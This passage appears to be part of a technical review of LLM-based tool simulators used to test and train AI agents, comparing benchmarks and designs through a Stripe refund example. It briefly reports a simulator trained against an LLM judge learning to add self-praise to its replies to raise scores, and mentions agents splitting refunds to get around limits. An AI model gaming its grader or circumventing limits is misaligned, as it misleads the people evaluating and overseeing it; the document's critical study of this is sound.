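A silent state error is a wrong update to the stored data that comes with a correct visible reply. For example, a refund simulator might reply "succeeded" to the $25 request but leave the refundable amount at $100. The agent has no way to notice the error. If the customer then demands the full $100, the simulator still has $100 recorded as refundable and approves a refund that Stripe would reject, so the silent error on the first call causes a false success on a later one.

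Liu and colleagues report that when DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini updated the state wrongly on calls with three or more changes, the visible reply was still correct 50–64% of the time. Their detailed results imply a higher share, about 61–82%. The published range matches those results only if it is a share of all calls with three or more changes, including those the models got right. With either figure, most of these errors came with a reply that gave the agent no sign of them.

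In the larger set, DeepSeek got the state wrong on all 100 calls with exactly three changes, even though every visible reply was right.

Claude and MiniMax had fewer silent errors in the original set because their replies, as well as their states, often failed to match. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models might be safer in systems that use mismatched replies as a warning. This seems doubtful, because a monitor needs the correct reply to detect a mismatch, and a developer who had the correct replies wouldn't need the simulator. Many of the mismatches were also only differences in format, so they would have triggered warnings for calls where the state was right.

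The harm from a silent error depends on whether anything reads the wrong data later. A missing log entry may never matter, but a wrong balance probably will. EnvSimBench scores each call separately, so it doesn't measure how often silent errors affect later replies. The risk is greater when testers grade an agent on the final state of the data, as Yao and colleagues do in τ-bench. If an LLM simulates the tools, that check can fail an agent that made every call correctly.

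Comparing replies one at a time, as Guo and colleagues did when they tested MirrorAPI, can also miss silent errors. A simulator could pass such a test and still keep the wrong balance, unless the test included later calls that read the balance.

### Side effects, invented values and invented rules

Models often overlooked the indirect effects of a call. When a call should have made three or more changes, including creating a new data item, and the model got the state wrong, it left out the new item in 68–79% of cases. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) had reported a similar weakness. It distinguished the direct result of an action, such as a tap turning on, from what the environment then does by itself, such as water filling a cup in the sink. GPT-4 predicted at most 59.9% of non-trivial state changes correctly.

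The models made a different kind of mistake when simulating a tool for returning borrowed equipment. The correct result updates four fields and adds a log entry. Claude, Gemini, GLM-5 and MiniMax all gave the main status field the same value, which was plausible for returned equipment but appeared nowhere in the code. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' general knowledge overriding the code they were given. Because four models made the same error, agreement between simulators isn't independent evidence that they are right. GPT-5.4 was the only model to get all four fields right, but it made up an identifier for the log entry that didn't match the real one.

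Some models invented rules. In one call, the agent submitted three wildlife observations, and the real code accepted them. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. Claude and MiniMax reported success but stored the wrong details.

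The models could also contradict the data they had just received. In one case, the prompt listed a task as "in progress", and the call was to mark it as completed. Three models returned false errors. DeepSeek's error was that the task was already completed, Gemini's was an unmet dependency that it had invented, and MiniMax's was that the task didn't exist.

These examples show that access to the state and code doesn't eliminate the problem, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often models invent a rule.

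### Unpredictable values and reasoning mode

Exact matching is sometimes unfair to the simulator. Login times and identifiers generated from the current time depend on the computer's clock when the code runs, so even careful reading would not reveal them. In the six models for which Liu and colleagues report the figure, 23–28% of wrong updates on calls with three or more changes involved at least one such value.

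These six models got 8–19% of the calls with three or more changes right. Counting every failure that involved an unpredictable value as correct would raise their scores to roughly 30–42%. This is an upper limit, because many of those failures, including most of the verify_otp predictions, contained other mistakes. Unpredictable values could therefore explain a substantial part of the low scores, but more than half of the predictions would still be wrong.

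Developers can also avoid this problem easily by having ordinary code supply the current time and generate identifiers, while the language model predicts the rest. A fairer benchmark would give the model those values or ignore them when scoring.

The main results also exclude extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on made little difference, although tracing a program step by step seems like a task where it would help. Overall Config Match was 39.0–43.5% with reasoning, versus 32.5–42.3% without it. On the calls that changed something, it was 19.0–24.7% with reasoning, versus 10.0–23.0% without it. DeepSeek improved by nine percentage points on those calls, and none of the other six models gained more than about two.

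The small gain from reasoning is surprising. Unpredictable values may partly explain it, since a model can't work out a clock reading by reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't break the reasoning results down by number of changes, so reasoning might still help with some kinds of call and hurt with others. Reasoning did fix most of Claude's formatting trouble, and its Feedback Match on calls that changed something rose from 12% to 61%.

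### Why failed calls look easy here

All seven models scored 100% on Config Match for the 20 failed calls. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o and o1-preview scored about 2 out of 10 on failed calls to unfamiliar tools when working from documentation alone.

The two tests measure different things. Config Match checks only that the model left the data unchanged. A simulator that returned "refund succeeded" for an impossible refund, but recorded no changes, would get full marks. Claude did something similar on one failed call, replying that a workout had been scheduled successfully. The LLM judge in the MirrorAPI test scored the reply, so Feedback Match is the better comparison. Six of the seven models matched 80–95% of the replies to failed calls. Claude matched 15%, mostly because of how it formatted its replies.

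Much of the remaining difference is probably due to how much information the models were given. A model with the state and the code can look up whether a charge exists and read the line that rejects the request if it doesn't. A model with only the documentation has neither, and the default prompt in the MirrorAPI test also discouraged it from reporting errors. Zhang's MIRAGE experiment supports this explanation, since a simulator did far better with a service's source code than without it. However, EnvSimBench doesn't test the same models on the same calls without the state or code, so it can't measure how much each one helps.

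Twenty calls are also very few. Even with no mistakes in 20 independent calls, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 14%.

### Training a small model to track state

Liu and colleagues also trained their own simulator, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 6,230 recorded calls, none from the benchmark's 167 environments. These included failed calls, calls that changed nothing, and calls that made few or many changes.

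The trained model scored 45.3% on Config Match and 79.5% on Feedback Match. The best large-model scores were 42.3% and 80.5%. The three-point lead on Config Match is only 12 calls out of 400, so it could be due to chance. Still, matching much larger models is a considerable achievement for one this small, and Liu and colleagues report that it cut costs by more than 90%.

The gains were concentrated in simpler calls. The small model scored 80% on calls with one change, 36% with two, 44% with three and 40% with four, beating every large model each time. With five changes it scored 2%, no better than the others, and with seven to twelve it scored 12%, worse than most of them. *From Word to World* gives more reason for optimism about training in general, reporting that sufficiently trained models captured coherent behavior in five text-based environments and improved predictably with more data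 and larger models. Liu and colleagues had few training examples with many changes, so more such examples might help.

They also replaced the larger models in Song and colleagues' pipeline for building environments with the small model. The pipeline then approved 204 environments instead of 191, an increase of 6.8%. This is weak evidence of better simulation, because a more lenient checker would also approve more environments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is partly circular, since the pipeline's quality filter overlaps with the model's training data.

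Another version of the small model, trained only on calls that changed something, had the highest Config Match, at 47.5%. It correctly left the data unchanged in 96% of the calls that should not have changed it. But all its visible replies on those calls were wrong, because it tended to return success messages even when the real tool had returned an error. A developer who chose a simulator by Config Match alone would have picked this one, and an agent tested with it would rarely have received an error when a request failed.

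## SynthTools, SIMSAT and Qwen-AgentWorld: simulators graded by another language model

Liu and colleagues could mark every simulated reply as right or wrong because they had each tool's code. Developers usually simulate tools that they can't run, so many use a second language model to grade the replies. An LLM judge can grade tens of thousands of replies, but how useful its grades are depends on what it compares the replies with.

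Suppose the agent has refunded $25 of the $100 charge and now looks up how much is still refundable. Stripe's records show $65 rather than the $75 you would expect, because an employee refunded $10 of the same charge by hand last week. The table shows three questions a judge could answer about the simulator's reply.

| Question | What the judge reads | Amounts it would accept | Referent |
|---|---|---|---|
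| Is the reply plausible? | The tool's description and the call | Anything up to $100 | None |
| Is it consistent with the history? | The same, plus earlier simulated replies | $75 | None |
| Does it match a real reply? | Stripe's reply to the same call | $65 | The real reply |

Only the comparison with Stripe uses a referent in NASA's sense. The simulated history isn't one, because the simulator generated it. A judge that checks a reply against that history or the tool's description tests whether the simulator follows its specification, which is verification. The people who rated the plausibility of ToolEmu's failures also had no referent.

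### Tools with no real counterpart

For SynthTools, Castellani and colleagues had a language model invent the tools before simulating them. The model divided each of 100 fields into subdomains, then tasks, then tools. Financial trading, for example, led to options strategies, then to estimating volatility, and finally to a calculator that prices options. Each tool's description lists its arguments, error messages and outputs.

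When the simulator receives a call, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types. A language model then checks subtler conditions, such as whether two lists have the same length. If the call passes, the model writes a reply, taking the answer from the record of the current state if it is there and inventing one if not.

The researchers tested the simulator with four kinds of call: malformed calls, calls that broke a documented rule, valid calls that needed new data, and valid calls whose answer was already in the state record. People inspected 200 replies to the first three kinds and found 94% correct. Code checked 498 replies to the fourth kind and found 98% correct, though this was an easy test because the simulator's prompt contained the answer.

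An LLM judge then graded eight to ten replies for each tool. It found no mistakes for 57% of the tools and one mistake for another 32%. The paper gives two figures for overall accuracy, 94% and 86.2%, and doesn't reconcile them. The counts of mistakes per tool are consistent with 94%. The 86.2% figure comes from a breakdown by type of check, where accuracy was 95.9% for basic errors in the arguments, 83.6% for documented rules and 82.5% for valid calls. Of the mistakes, 58.3% were false errors, 31.5% had the right status but the wrong content, and 10.0% were false successes.

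Castellani and colleagues consider this mix favorable because a false error prompts the pipeline to try again, while a false success enters the training data. This makes sense for collecting data, but in a release test a false error can hide an agent's failure.

The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases. People checked its verdicts in 200 of the 698, where many of the replies contained deliberate mistakes, such as accepting a start date later than the end date. In the other 498, code had already determined the correct answer. The agreement therefore measures how well the judge detects replies that contradict the tool's own description or state record, but not whether it can recognize what a real tool would do.

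For an invented tool, no such fact exists. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks a regulation database for an entry that doesn't exist. The reply has the status "PASS" and the code 200, which normally means success, but its text reports an invalid identifier. Real services differ in whether they report errors this way. A developer could check a real database by sending the call, but this database is invented, so validation against reality is undefined and more testing can't provide it. A simulator of an invented tool, like a simulator of a tool that nobody has written yet, usually can't get past level 1 of NASA's validation scale.

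The test on ACEBench, a benchmark with coded tools, is the nearest thing to a comparison with a referent. The simulator matched 151 of 161 replies, including every reply for 14 of the 20 tools. Most of the mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the login before the arguments. If the calls were independent, the 95% interval for the match rate would be about 89–97%. This is good evidence for those 20 tools, but it can't validate the 73,883 invented ones.

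Castellani and colleagues also reduced their collection of 85,447 tools by discarding those that were hard to simulate. Many of the mistakes on valid calls arose because a tool's description didn't cover some outcome, so the simulator had to make it up. Dropping such tools is a sensible way to clean a training set, but a shop that uses Stripe can't replace it with a better-documented tool. The simulator's accuracy on the remaining tools is therefore a poor guide to how well it would imitate Stripe.

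### Consistency with a simulated history

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SIMSAT, which also uses invented tools but puts more effort into tracking state. Given a list of 12 domains, language models designed 65 apps with 1,062 tools and wrote tasks for them. The language model GLM-5.1 then played both the agent and the simulator.

Code rejects malformed calls with a fixed error message. For other calls, the simulator reads the tool's description, the arguments, a user profile, the date, and the earlier calls to the same app. It doesn't receive calls to other apps, so a purchase in a shopping app won't lower the balance in a banking app unless the simulator happens to guess it. The simulator also reads the agent's task. This helps it invent relevant data, but may make the app more accommodating than a real one, which has no access to the task.

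In one example, the agent removes every item over $20 from a food delivery cart. The simulator generates a cart with five products, and after each removal it returns a total that is correct to the cent, including the delivery fee and recalculated tax. A later look at the cart shows the three remaining products. The consistency is impressive, but the simulator keeps the delivery fee at $3.99 throughout, and a real delivery company might charge more for a small order.

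Before the agent sees a reply, code checks its structure. GLM-5.1 then judges replies to read calls, which only look something up, and the simulator revises any reply that fails. Replies to write calls, which change data, need only the right structure. Lee and colleagues argue that these replies are usually simple acknowledgments, so judging them would add overhead for little gain. This is a serious gap for refunds, because a reply of "succeeded" to the impossible $100 refund has the right structure and would pass.

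The researchers had a newer commercial model judge all 26,716 of the simulator's replies in 1,000 successful runs, and it rated 96.0% valid. They also picked out 469 reads whose correct answer depended on an earlier write, and the judge accepted 88.7% of those. A refund test depends on such reads, but they make up less than 2% of the calls and so barely affect the overall rate.

All 469 reads in the sample had already passed GLM-5.1's own consistency check, but the newer model rejected 11.3% of them. Lee and colleagues don't report a human review of these replies, so either model could be wrong where they disagree.

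Lee and colleagues report 95% agreement between people and an LLM judge on whether the agent had solved its task in 200 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement). For one of the two task formats, they told the judge that the tools' output might be synthetic and that it should concentrate on the agent's logic. If a simulated tool returns a false balance and the agent reasons perfectly from it, both the judge and the human reviewer should approve the run. Lee and colleagues treat the agreement as support for the quality of the dataset, which is fair for the agent's behavior, but the agreement is not evidence that the simulated replies are accurate.

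### From single replies to whole runs

A 96.0% success rate sounds high, but the runs averaged about 27 calls. If each reply had an independent 96% chance of being valid, the share of runs without an invalid reply would be

0.96^26.7 ≈ 0.34.

About two-thirds of runs would then contain at least one reply that the judge rejected.

Independence is doubtful, however, because some tools are harder to simulate than others and a wrong total early in a run can lead to more wrong totals later. Invalid replies probably cluster in certain runs, leaving more runs with none. Run length also matters. If half the runs had 10 calls and half had 44, the average would still be 27, but about 42% of runs would have no invalid reply.

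The published totals don't show how many of the 1,000 runs contained an invalid reply. A 4% error rate over 26,716 replies is about 1,069 invalid replies. Spread evenly, these would put at least one in every run, but if every reply in an affected run were invalid, they would fill only about 40 runs and leave 96% with none. Lee and colleagues could resolve this by reporting how many runs had no invalid reply.

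A run in which the judge finds no errors shows only that the simulator was consistent with itself, because the judge takes the history as given and counts a reply that repeats an earlier mistake as valid.

Evaluating only successful runs probably also makes the simulator look better. SIMSAT started with 25,729 tasks and kept 13,506 runs. It abandoned 1,924 runs because the simulator timed out or couldn't produce an acceptable reply, and a judge rejected another 5,176 in which the agent had finished but not solved the task properly. Bad simulator replies may have caused some of those failures, and the evaluation excludes these replies along with the failed runs. If 10% of the replies in discarded runs were invalid and those runs were as long as the kept ones, overall validity would fall to about 93%. If errors were also independent, only about one run in five would have no invalid replies.

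Discarding failed runs is reasonable when the goal is to collect good training examples. In a release test, the shop most needs to examine the failed runs, because it has to find out whether the agent or the simulator was at fault. The 96.0% figure doesn't apply to failed runs.

The lower figure for reads after writes is also more relevant to the shop. If an agent looks up the charge after each of three refunds, and each lookup independently has an 88.7% chance of being valid, all three will be valid in about 70% of runs.

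### When the judge sees the real reply

Qwen-AgentWorld is a pair of language models that the Qwen team trained to simulate environments. The training data includes more than 10 million records of interactions with seven kinds of real environments, such as tool calls, web searches and command-line terminals. Each model reasons about how the environment would respond before writing each reply.

The team's benchmark contains 2,170 actions taken by agents in real environments, each with the reply that the environment gave. The judge, GPT-5.2, reads the real and simulated replies together and gives the simulated one a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

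- format, meaning whether it has the right structure
- factuality, meaning whether the stated facts are correct
- consistency with earlier turns
- realism, meaning whether it behaves as the real environment did
- quality, meaning whether it is complete without being too long

This design has a proper referent. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.71 out of 100, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the model it was built from. On tool calls, the category closest to the refund example, the special training made almost no difference to the larger model, which scored 68.24 with it and 68.31 without it.

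However, the *Qwen-AgentWorld* grading rules require only some of a simulated reply to match the referent. Content that follows from the session must match the real reply, but information that existed beforehand and was never shown to the simulator only has to be plausible. This is fair to the simulator, which has no access to what was in a database. But in the refund example, the previous week's $10 refund is information of this kind, so the judge could accept $75 even though it is given Stripe's answer of $65.

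Averaging the five dimensions can also hide a serious mistake. A false success that scores 1 each for factuality and realism but 5 on the other three averages 3.4. A reply with the correct error message but a clumsy format could easily score lower, even though it would lead the agent to the right next step.

The paper doesn't report how well its judge agrees with people. It compares three judge models, which ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 (where 1 means an identical order). Their absolute scores differed systematically, with GPT-5.2 the strictest. The judge is therefore better suited to choosing between simulators than to deciding whether one is good enough, since a threshold such as 80 would mean something different with each judge. The paper also doesn't set a threshold for an acceptable match.

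Scores from a judge also become less trustworthy when developers train a simulator to raise them. During training, the Qwen team found that the model was adding self-praise to its replies, such as a statement that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An agent could mistake such a statement for confirmation of a refund. The team then based a tenth of the training reward on coded checks, required exact matches for predictable content, and separated the reply from the model's reasoning before grading. These measures probably help, but the other nine-tenths still came from an LLM judge scoring the same five dimensions as the benchmark.

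Coded checks, run on different cases from the main benchmark, rank the simulators differently from the judge. GPT-5.4 came first with 72.93%, and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came fourth with 67.12%, although the paper's text places it second. Because the cases differ, the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a team would pick a different simulator depending on whether it used the judge's scores or the coded checks.

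For the shop in the refund example, the checks on failed tool calls are much more informative than an overall score of 58.71. In each case, the real tool had returned an error, and the code checked whether the simulated reply contained a suitable one. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 75.7% of these checks and GPT-5.4 passed 84.5%. Some of the failures may have been unsuitable error messages rather than false successes, so the rates of false success were at most about 24% and 16%.

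### Why training can tolerate errors

All three groups built their simulators mainly to train agents, and they can test that use directly. If the trained agent does better on tools the simulator had no part in, the training worked, no matter how many of the simulator's replies were wrong. The table gives some of the reported gains, with scores in percent.

| Simulator used in training | Trained model | Test | Before | After |
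|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthTools | Qwen3-4B | ACEBench | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| SynthTools | Qwen3-4B | Berkeley function-calling test, live category | 43.2 | 53.8 |
| SIMSAT without history | Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, normal tasks | 25.2 | 58.7 |
| SIMSAT | Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, normal tasks | 25.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld without special instructions | Qwen3.5-35B | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld with special instructions | Qwen3.5-35B | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |

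The best evidence that training can work despite simulator errors comes from the version of SIMSAT without history. That simulator receives only the current call, so it has no record of which items an agent has already removed from a cart. Training with it still produced about two-thirds of the full gain on AppWorld, a coded benchmark of everyday apps. But on office tasks that involved two apps, the same training lowered the scores of two of the seven models, in one case from 69.1% to 60.7%.

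These gains are only indirect evidence about the simulators, because the small models also learned from the larger agents whose runs they imitated, and an excellent agent can apparently make up for a mediocre simulator. SIMSAT's agent, GLM-5.1, scores 86.5% on AppWorld without any of this training. When Lee and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning from the training data, the score fell from the 74.5% in the table to 56.1%.

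Qwen-AgentWorld trained its agents differently, by letting them practise in the simulation and rewarding success. The quality of the simulation mattered more with this method. Practice improved scores on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks across 32 applications, only when the simulator received instructions about how to respond, including which errors to introduce.

For web search, the Qwen team deliberately had the simulator invent whole worlds, including a smartphone market in 2029, so that the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to search. On a benchmark of real web research, the agent trained this way scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine. Because the simulator's replies were meant to be fictional, a referent for each one would have been of little use.

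The simulator also affected how the agent searched. It deliberately withheld details from its search results, and the agent learned to open about four full pages per task. The agent trained on live search learned that the summaries were often enough and opened about 1.5. The Qwen team could discover this difference because it later tested both agents on the real web. A shop that relies on simulated runs to approve its refund agent has no such test before the agent starts paying out money.

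## MCP-Persona, Firefly and Gecko: simulators built on code, recordings or rules

In most of the simulators described so far, a language model writes each reply while the agent works, so any reply can contain made-up details. Three projects from 2026 leave less for the model to make up. *MCP-Persona* answers the agent with programs that a model wrote in advance, one for each tool. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded replies where it can. *Gecko* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to reject malformed calls, then has a model reply to the rest.

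### Writing the tool as code

MCP-Persona is a benchmark of personal apps such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. Its developers opened test accounts and turned the apps' tools into Python programs:

1. People wrote valid calls for each tool, sent them to the live service and recorded the replies.
2. A language model altered these calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining arguments that contradict each other. The developers sent these to the live service too.
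3. A second model checked whether each bad call had produced a proper error message or an unexpected breakdown. The developers kept only the proper errors.
4. They arranged each app's data as a tree, in which a Lark user has calendars and a calendar has events. A model wrote code to read and change this data.
5. A model wrote a program for each tool, working from the tool's schema, the recorded calls and the data-handling code.

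From then on, no language model writes the replies. A refund tool built this way would store the charge's remaining $75 in a file, and a line of code would compare each request with that amount.

To test the programs, the developers had to separate faulty code from missing data. Even a simulator with perfect rules will reject a message to a colleague who is missing from its data. The developers took 50 recorded interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half of them successful, and worked out from each one what data Lark must have held just before the call. They loaded this data into the simulator and sent it the same arguments. An LLM judge read each reply in full to decide whether the call had succeeded, because a real service can report success in one field and put an error code in another.

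| Simulator | Correct successes | False errors | Correct errors | False successes | Agreement | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 | 13 | 17 | 8 | 58% | 23 |
| Code from recorded calls | 23 | 2 | 24 | 1 | 94% | 74 |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The test is also balanced between successes and failures, so a simulator that approved everything would score only 50%. But with one false success in 25 failed calls, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. That estimate is too uncertain to use in deciding whether an agent may pay out money.

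The test covers only one app, and the paper doesn't say whether the model had seen any of the 50 interactions when it wrote the code. The reconstruction also makes the task easier. If Stripe refuses a refund because only $75 is left, the tester knows from the refusal to put $75 in the simulator's data. This is a fair way to test the code's logic, but in an ordinary agent test nobody knows the right reply in advance. The comparison also covers only the replies, not the data after the call, so it could miss silent state errors like those in EnvSimBench.

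### State that a record leaves out

A record of calls may not contain enough information to rebuild the state behind them. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, using the agent's original code. The printed output, database changes and test result all matched the original in 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 runs matched. Most of this difference came from unimportant text about when logins expire, and ignoring printed output reduced it from 26 runs to four.

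One case passed every check under both methods, yet the two reconstructions behaved differently afterward. The agent had logged in 20 times, but its output showed only the first login token (a temporary password for later calls). All 20 logins had produced the same token in one reconstruction and 20 different tokens in the other. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. The app refused the change in the reconstruction where the tokens were identical and made it in the one where they differed.

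A developer who rebuilds Stripe's state from an agent's calls has the same problem. If an employee refunded $10 by hand and the refund didn't appear in any reply, the reconstructed charge will have $10 more left to refund than the real charge.

### Code that runs but has the wrong rules

A coded tool applies the same rule every time, even if the rule is wrong. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which models write stand-ins for the components that a piece of software depends on. They used 165 tasks from real projects and hid the components' actual code from the coding agents. With one agent, 96% of the Python test cases passed, but the code that set the stand-ins' replies scored only 49 out of 100 for agreement with the reference versions. Some mismatches may have been acceptable alternatives, but passing tests was clearly weak evidence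 of correct behavior.

MCP-Persona's method should do better because the model works from real replies, but it still has to infer how the tool behaves between the recorded cases. Suppose the recordings for a $100 charge include a $75 refund that succeeds and a $150 refund that fails. A program that limits refunds to $120 fits both recordings, but it would approve a $110 refund, which Stripe would reject.

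Correct simulator code can also become wrong when the real tool changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a change in GitHub's tool server for agents. If an agent created a code repository without saying who could see it, version 1.3 made it public and version 1.4 made it private. A simulator written from the older version would report leaks that the current tool prevents.

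### Replaying recorded replies

Lu and colleagues built Firefly to train agents on lookup tasks, such as checking whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first. They found about 3,000 tool servers and kept 240, which provide 993 tools. They excluded servers that store data between calls or require a user's login, so a tool like Stripe's would be excluded for both reasons. A language model then explored the remaining tools, and the researchers stored every call and reply.

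When an agent later makes a call, the simulator handles it in one of four ways. The table shows how often each occurred in 124,765 calls.

| Agent's call | Simulator's reply | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to a stored call | The stored reply | 33.1% |
| Same meaning as a stored call, in a model's judgment | The stored reply | 18.4% |
| Different in a minor detail, such as the file format | A new reply, which a model bases on stored ones | 13.8% |
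| Different in meaning from the similar stored calls | An error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were byte-identical to real output. This figure leaves out the rejected calls:

(33.1 + 18.4) / (100 − 34.7) ≈ 0.789.

Only 51.5% of all calls got a real recorded reply, and some of those replies may have been the wrong recording. For the 18.4%, a model judged that two differently worded calls meant the same thing. If it was mistaken, the agent would get a real reply to a different call. A byte-by-byte comparison with the store can't detect such a mistake.

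### Valid calls without a recording

An error for an unrecorded call is false if the real tool would have accepted the call. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that most rejected calls were wrong anyway. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. But the errors could also have caused some of the failures, because an agent that makes a valid new call and gets an error is more likely to fail. The tools keep no state and need no login, so the researchers could easily send a sample of rejected calls to the live tools and count how many work.

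In training, false errors may teach an agent to stay close to the recorded routes. In a comparison, false errors penalize an agent that finds a different valid route. In a release test, they can hide harm by blocking it, for example when an agent tries to split a refund to get around a limit.

Other systems treat missing recordings differently. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a model writes a reply based on the eight most similar recordings. The developers log each of these calls so that they can get the real reply later, and they keep the invented replies out of the main store. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that by default ends the replay at the first unrecorded call. This is better for a release test because the tester can see which call had no recording, but it also ends many tests early. If each call independently had Firefly's 34.7% chance of rejection, only about 28% of three-call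 tasks would finish (0.653³).

Replay is even less suitable for tools that change data. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (2016) describes an early system that generated replies from recorded messages but ignored the effects of previous requests. Like MirrorAPI, it couldn't track how much of a charge was left to refund. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (2025) derives a model of the service's state from recordings, which could avoid this mistake. But that model can't determine the right reply to types or sequences of requests that the recordings don't contain.

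Recordings also go out of date. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated recorded calls on live servers, and only 36% of the 115 completed calls to AI and agent tools still returned the recorded result. Version numbers don't reliably reveal such changes. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same calls to 16 servers for 77 days, and seven tools' replies changed although every server kept the same version number. Old replies suit Firefly's training tasks, where the answer has to stay fixed, but a refund agent tested on them could learn outdated refund rules.

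### Checking calls before a model replies

Zhang and colleagues designed Gecko to let an agent rehearse its calls before it uses the real tools. Ordinary code first checks that each call has the required arguments, with the right types and within any stated limits. A language model then looks for errors in meaning, such as "Seattle" in a field for a country. If the call passes, another model writes the reply.

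The researchers tested these checks on calls that GPT-4o wrote for a public benchmark, and people labeled the faulty ones. Gecko accepted every correct call and caught every malformed one. It caught 63–71% of the errors in meaning, depending on which of three models did the checking.

Neither check can verify whether a charge exists or how much of it remains, because the call doesn't contain that information. The response then depends on the model's prompt, which instructs it to invent missing data for lookups instead of reporting that nothing was found. For calls that change data, the model is to report success unless that would contradict the earlier state. A refund on a made-up charge number should therefore succeed. Gecko should reject the second refund, of $100, only if its summary of the task includes the remaining $75.

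This makes sense for rehearsal, since an unnecessary "not found" could derail a good plan, and the real tool still determines the final result. In a release test, the real tool isn't run afterwards, and the same prompt would produce false successes.

Zhang and colleagues tested Gecko's fidelity indirectly, as described earlier, and found that a judge recognized somewhat fewer successful tasks with simulated replies than with real tools. The "real" tools were the benchmark's own coded tools, not live services. The judge also saw the agent's calls, so it could reach the right verdict even when a reply was wrong. The researchers say they had no correct answers to check individual replies against, but they could have sent each call to both the coded tool and Gecko, as Castellani and colleagues did with ACEBench.

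For another benchmark, they simulated only the calls that change data and let the agent use the original tools for lookups, because an invented database gave poor results. This is safe and leaves less to invent, but the real and simulated results can be inconsistent. For example, after a simulated $25 refund, a lookup in the real database would still show the full $100 unless the developer corrected the reply.

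### Reproducing the past and predicting a new action

All three designs depend on evidence about earlier calls, but a new agent may do things nobody has recorded. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) tested how much a simulator's perfect match with past records shows about its accuracy on new actions. They studied programs that language models had written to simulate loan applications, pharmacies, factories and computer clusters.

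In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program ignored the recorded times and always used one day. It reproduced every recorded outcome, but when the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it predicted a time that was a day too late.

In the main test, researchers put what-if questions with known answers to 62 programs written by Claude models, for a total of 7,056 program-question pairs. They then compared several ways of deciding which answers to trust.

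| Condition for trusting an answer | Share of pairs with a trusted answer | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Program passed its platform's own check, if any | 90.0% | 277 |
| Program also reproduced the records exactly | 85.1% | 207 |
| Program reproduced the records and passed randomly chosen tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Program reproduced the records and passed tests aimed at the change in question | 80.1% | 5 |

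About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from programs that had reproduced the records perfectly. Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 followed a change to the probabilities of cases taking different routes. Those probabilities never varied in the records, so a program could ignore them and still match the records.

A refund simulator can fail in the same way. Suppose a shop has 500 recorded refunds, none of which Stripe refused. One simulator approves refunds up to the remaining charge, and another approves every refund. Both match all 500 records, but only the first refuses the customer who demands another $100. Some of the simulators in Zhang's MIRAGE experiment made this kind of mistake.

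Researchers can run the targeted tests without knowing the right answer. For the loan program, they added an hour to another applicant's form and checked that this applicant's results changed and that nothing earlier did. A shop could reduce the remaining charge to $20 and check that the simulator now refuses a $25 refund. But these tests rely on stated rules, so they can't reveal a rule that Stripe never documented. The method also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers.

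The researchers studied business processes, not agent tools. Of the 207 errors that went undetected in the comparison with records, 202 came from one program-writing platform, while the 16 programs from a coding agent made no errors. Both good and faulty simulators can therefore match past records, so a match alone doesn't show which kind a developer has. The programs did worse on changed processes. When the researchers added one worker to a team in the loan and pharmacy processes, 47.1% of the programs' answers were wrong.

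### What becomes easier to show under NASA's standard

These designs help most with verification. A developer can run thousands of ordinary software tests on a coded tool or a rule, and compare replayed output with the store byte by byte. Firefly's 78.9% is evidence of this kind because it shows that the simulator returned stored replies unchanged. Version control is also simpler for code, recordings and rules than for a language model that its provider may update.

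Data pedigree also improves, though unevenly. An assessor can trace a replayed reply to a particular call on a live server. The undisclosed training data of the model that wrote a coded tool matters less, because anyone can read the finished program. Gecko improves little, because an ordinary language model still writes the content of each reply.

Robustness is easiest to measure for code, which takes little effort to rerun with changed inputs. Lu and colleagues also provide some evidence of robustness for Firefly. When they replaced the model behind both the simulator and the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the trained agent's scores rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the scores of 15 successive versions of the agent still followed nearly the same pattern (correlation 0.96). Changing the model may therefore affect comparisons between agents less than it affects absolute success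 rates.

Validation still requires the real tool's replies to calls that the developers didn't use to build the simulator, so Firefly's matches with its own recordings don't count. Of the three projects, only MCP-Persona compares individual simulated replies with those of a live service. That comparison could support level 2 for the Lark tools if the test interactions were new to the model.

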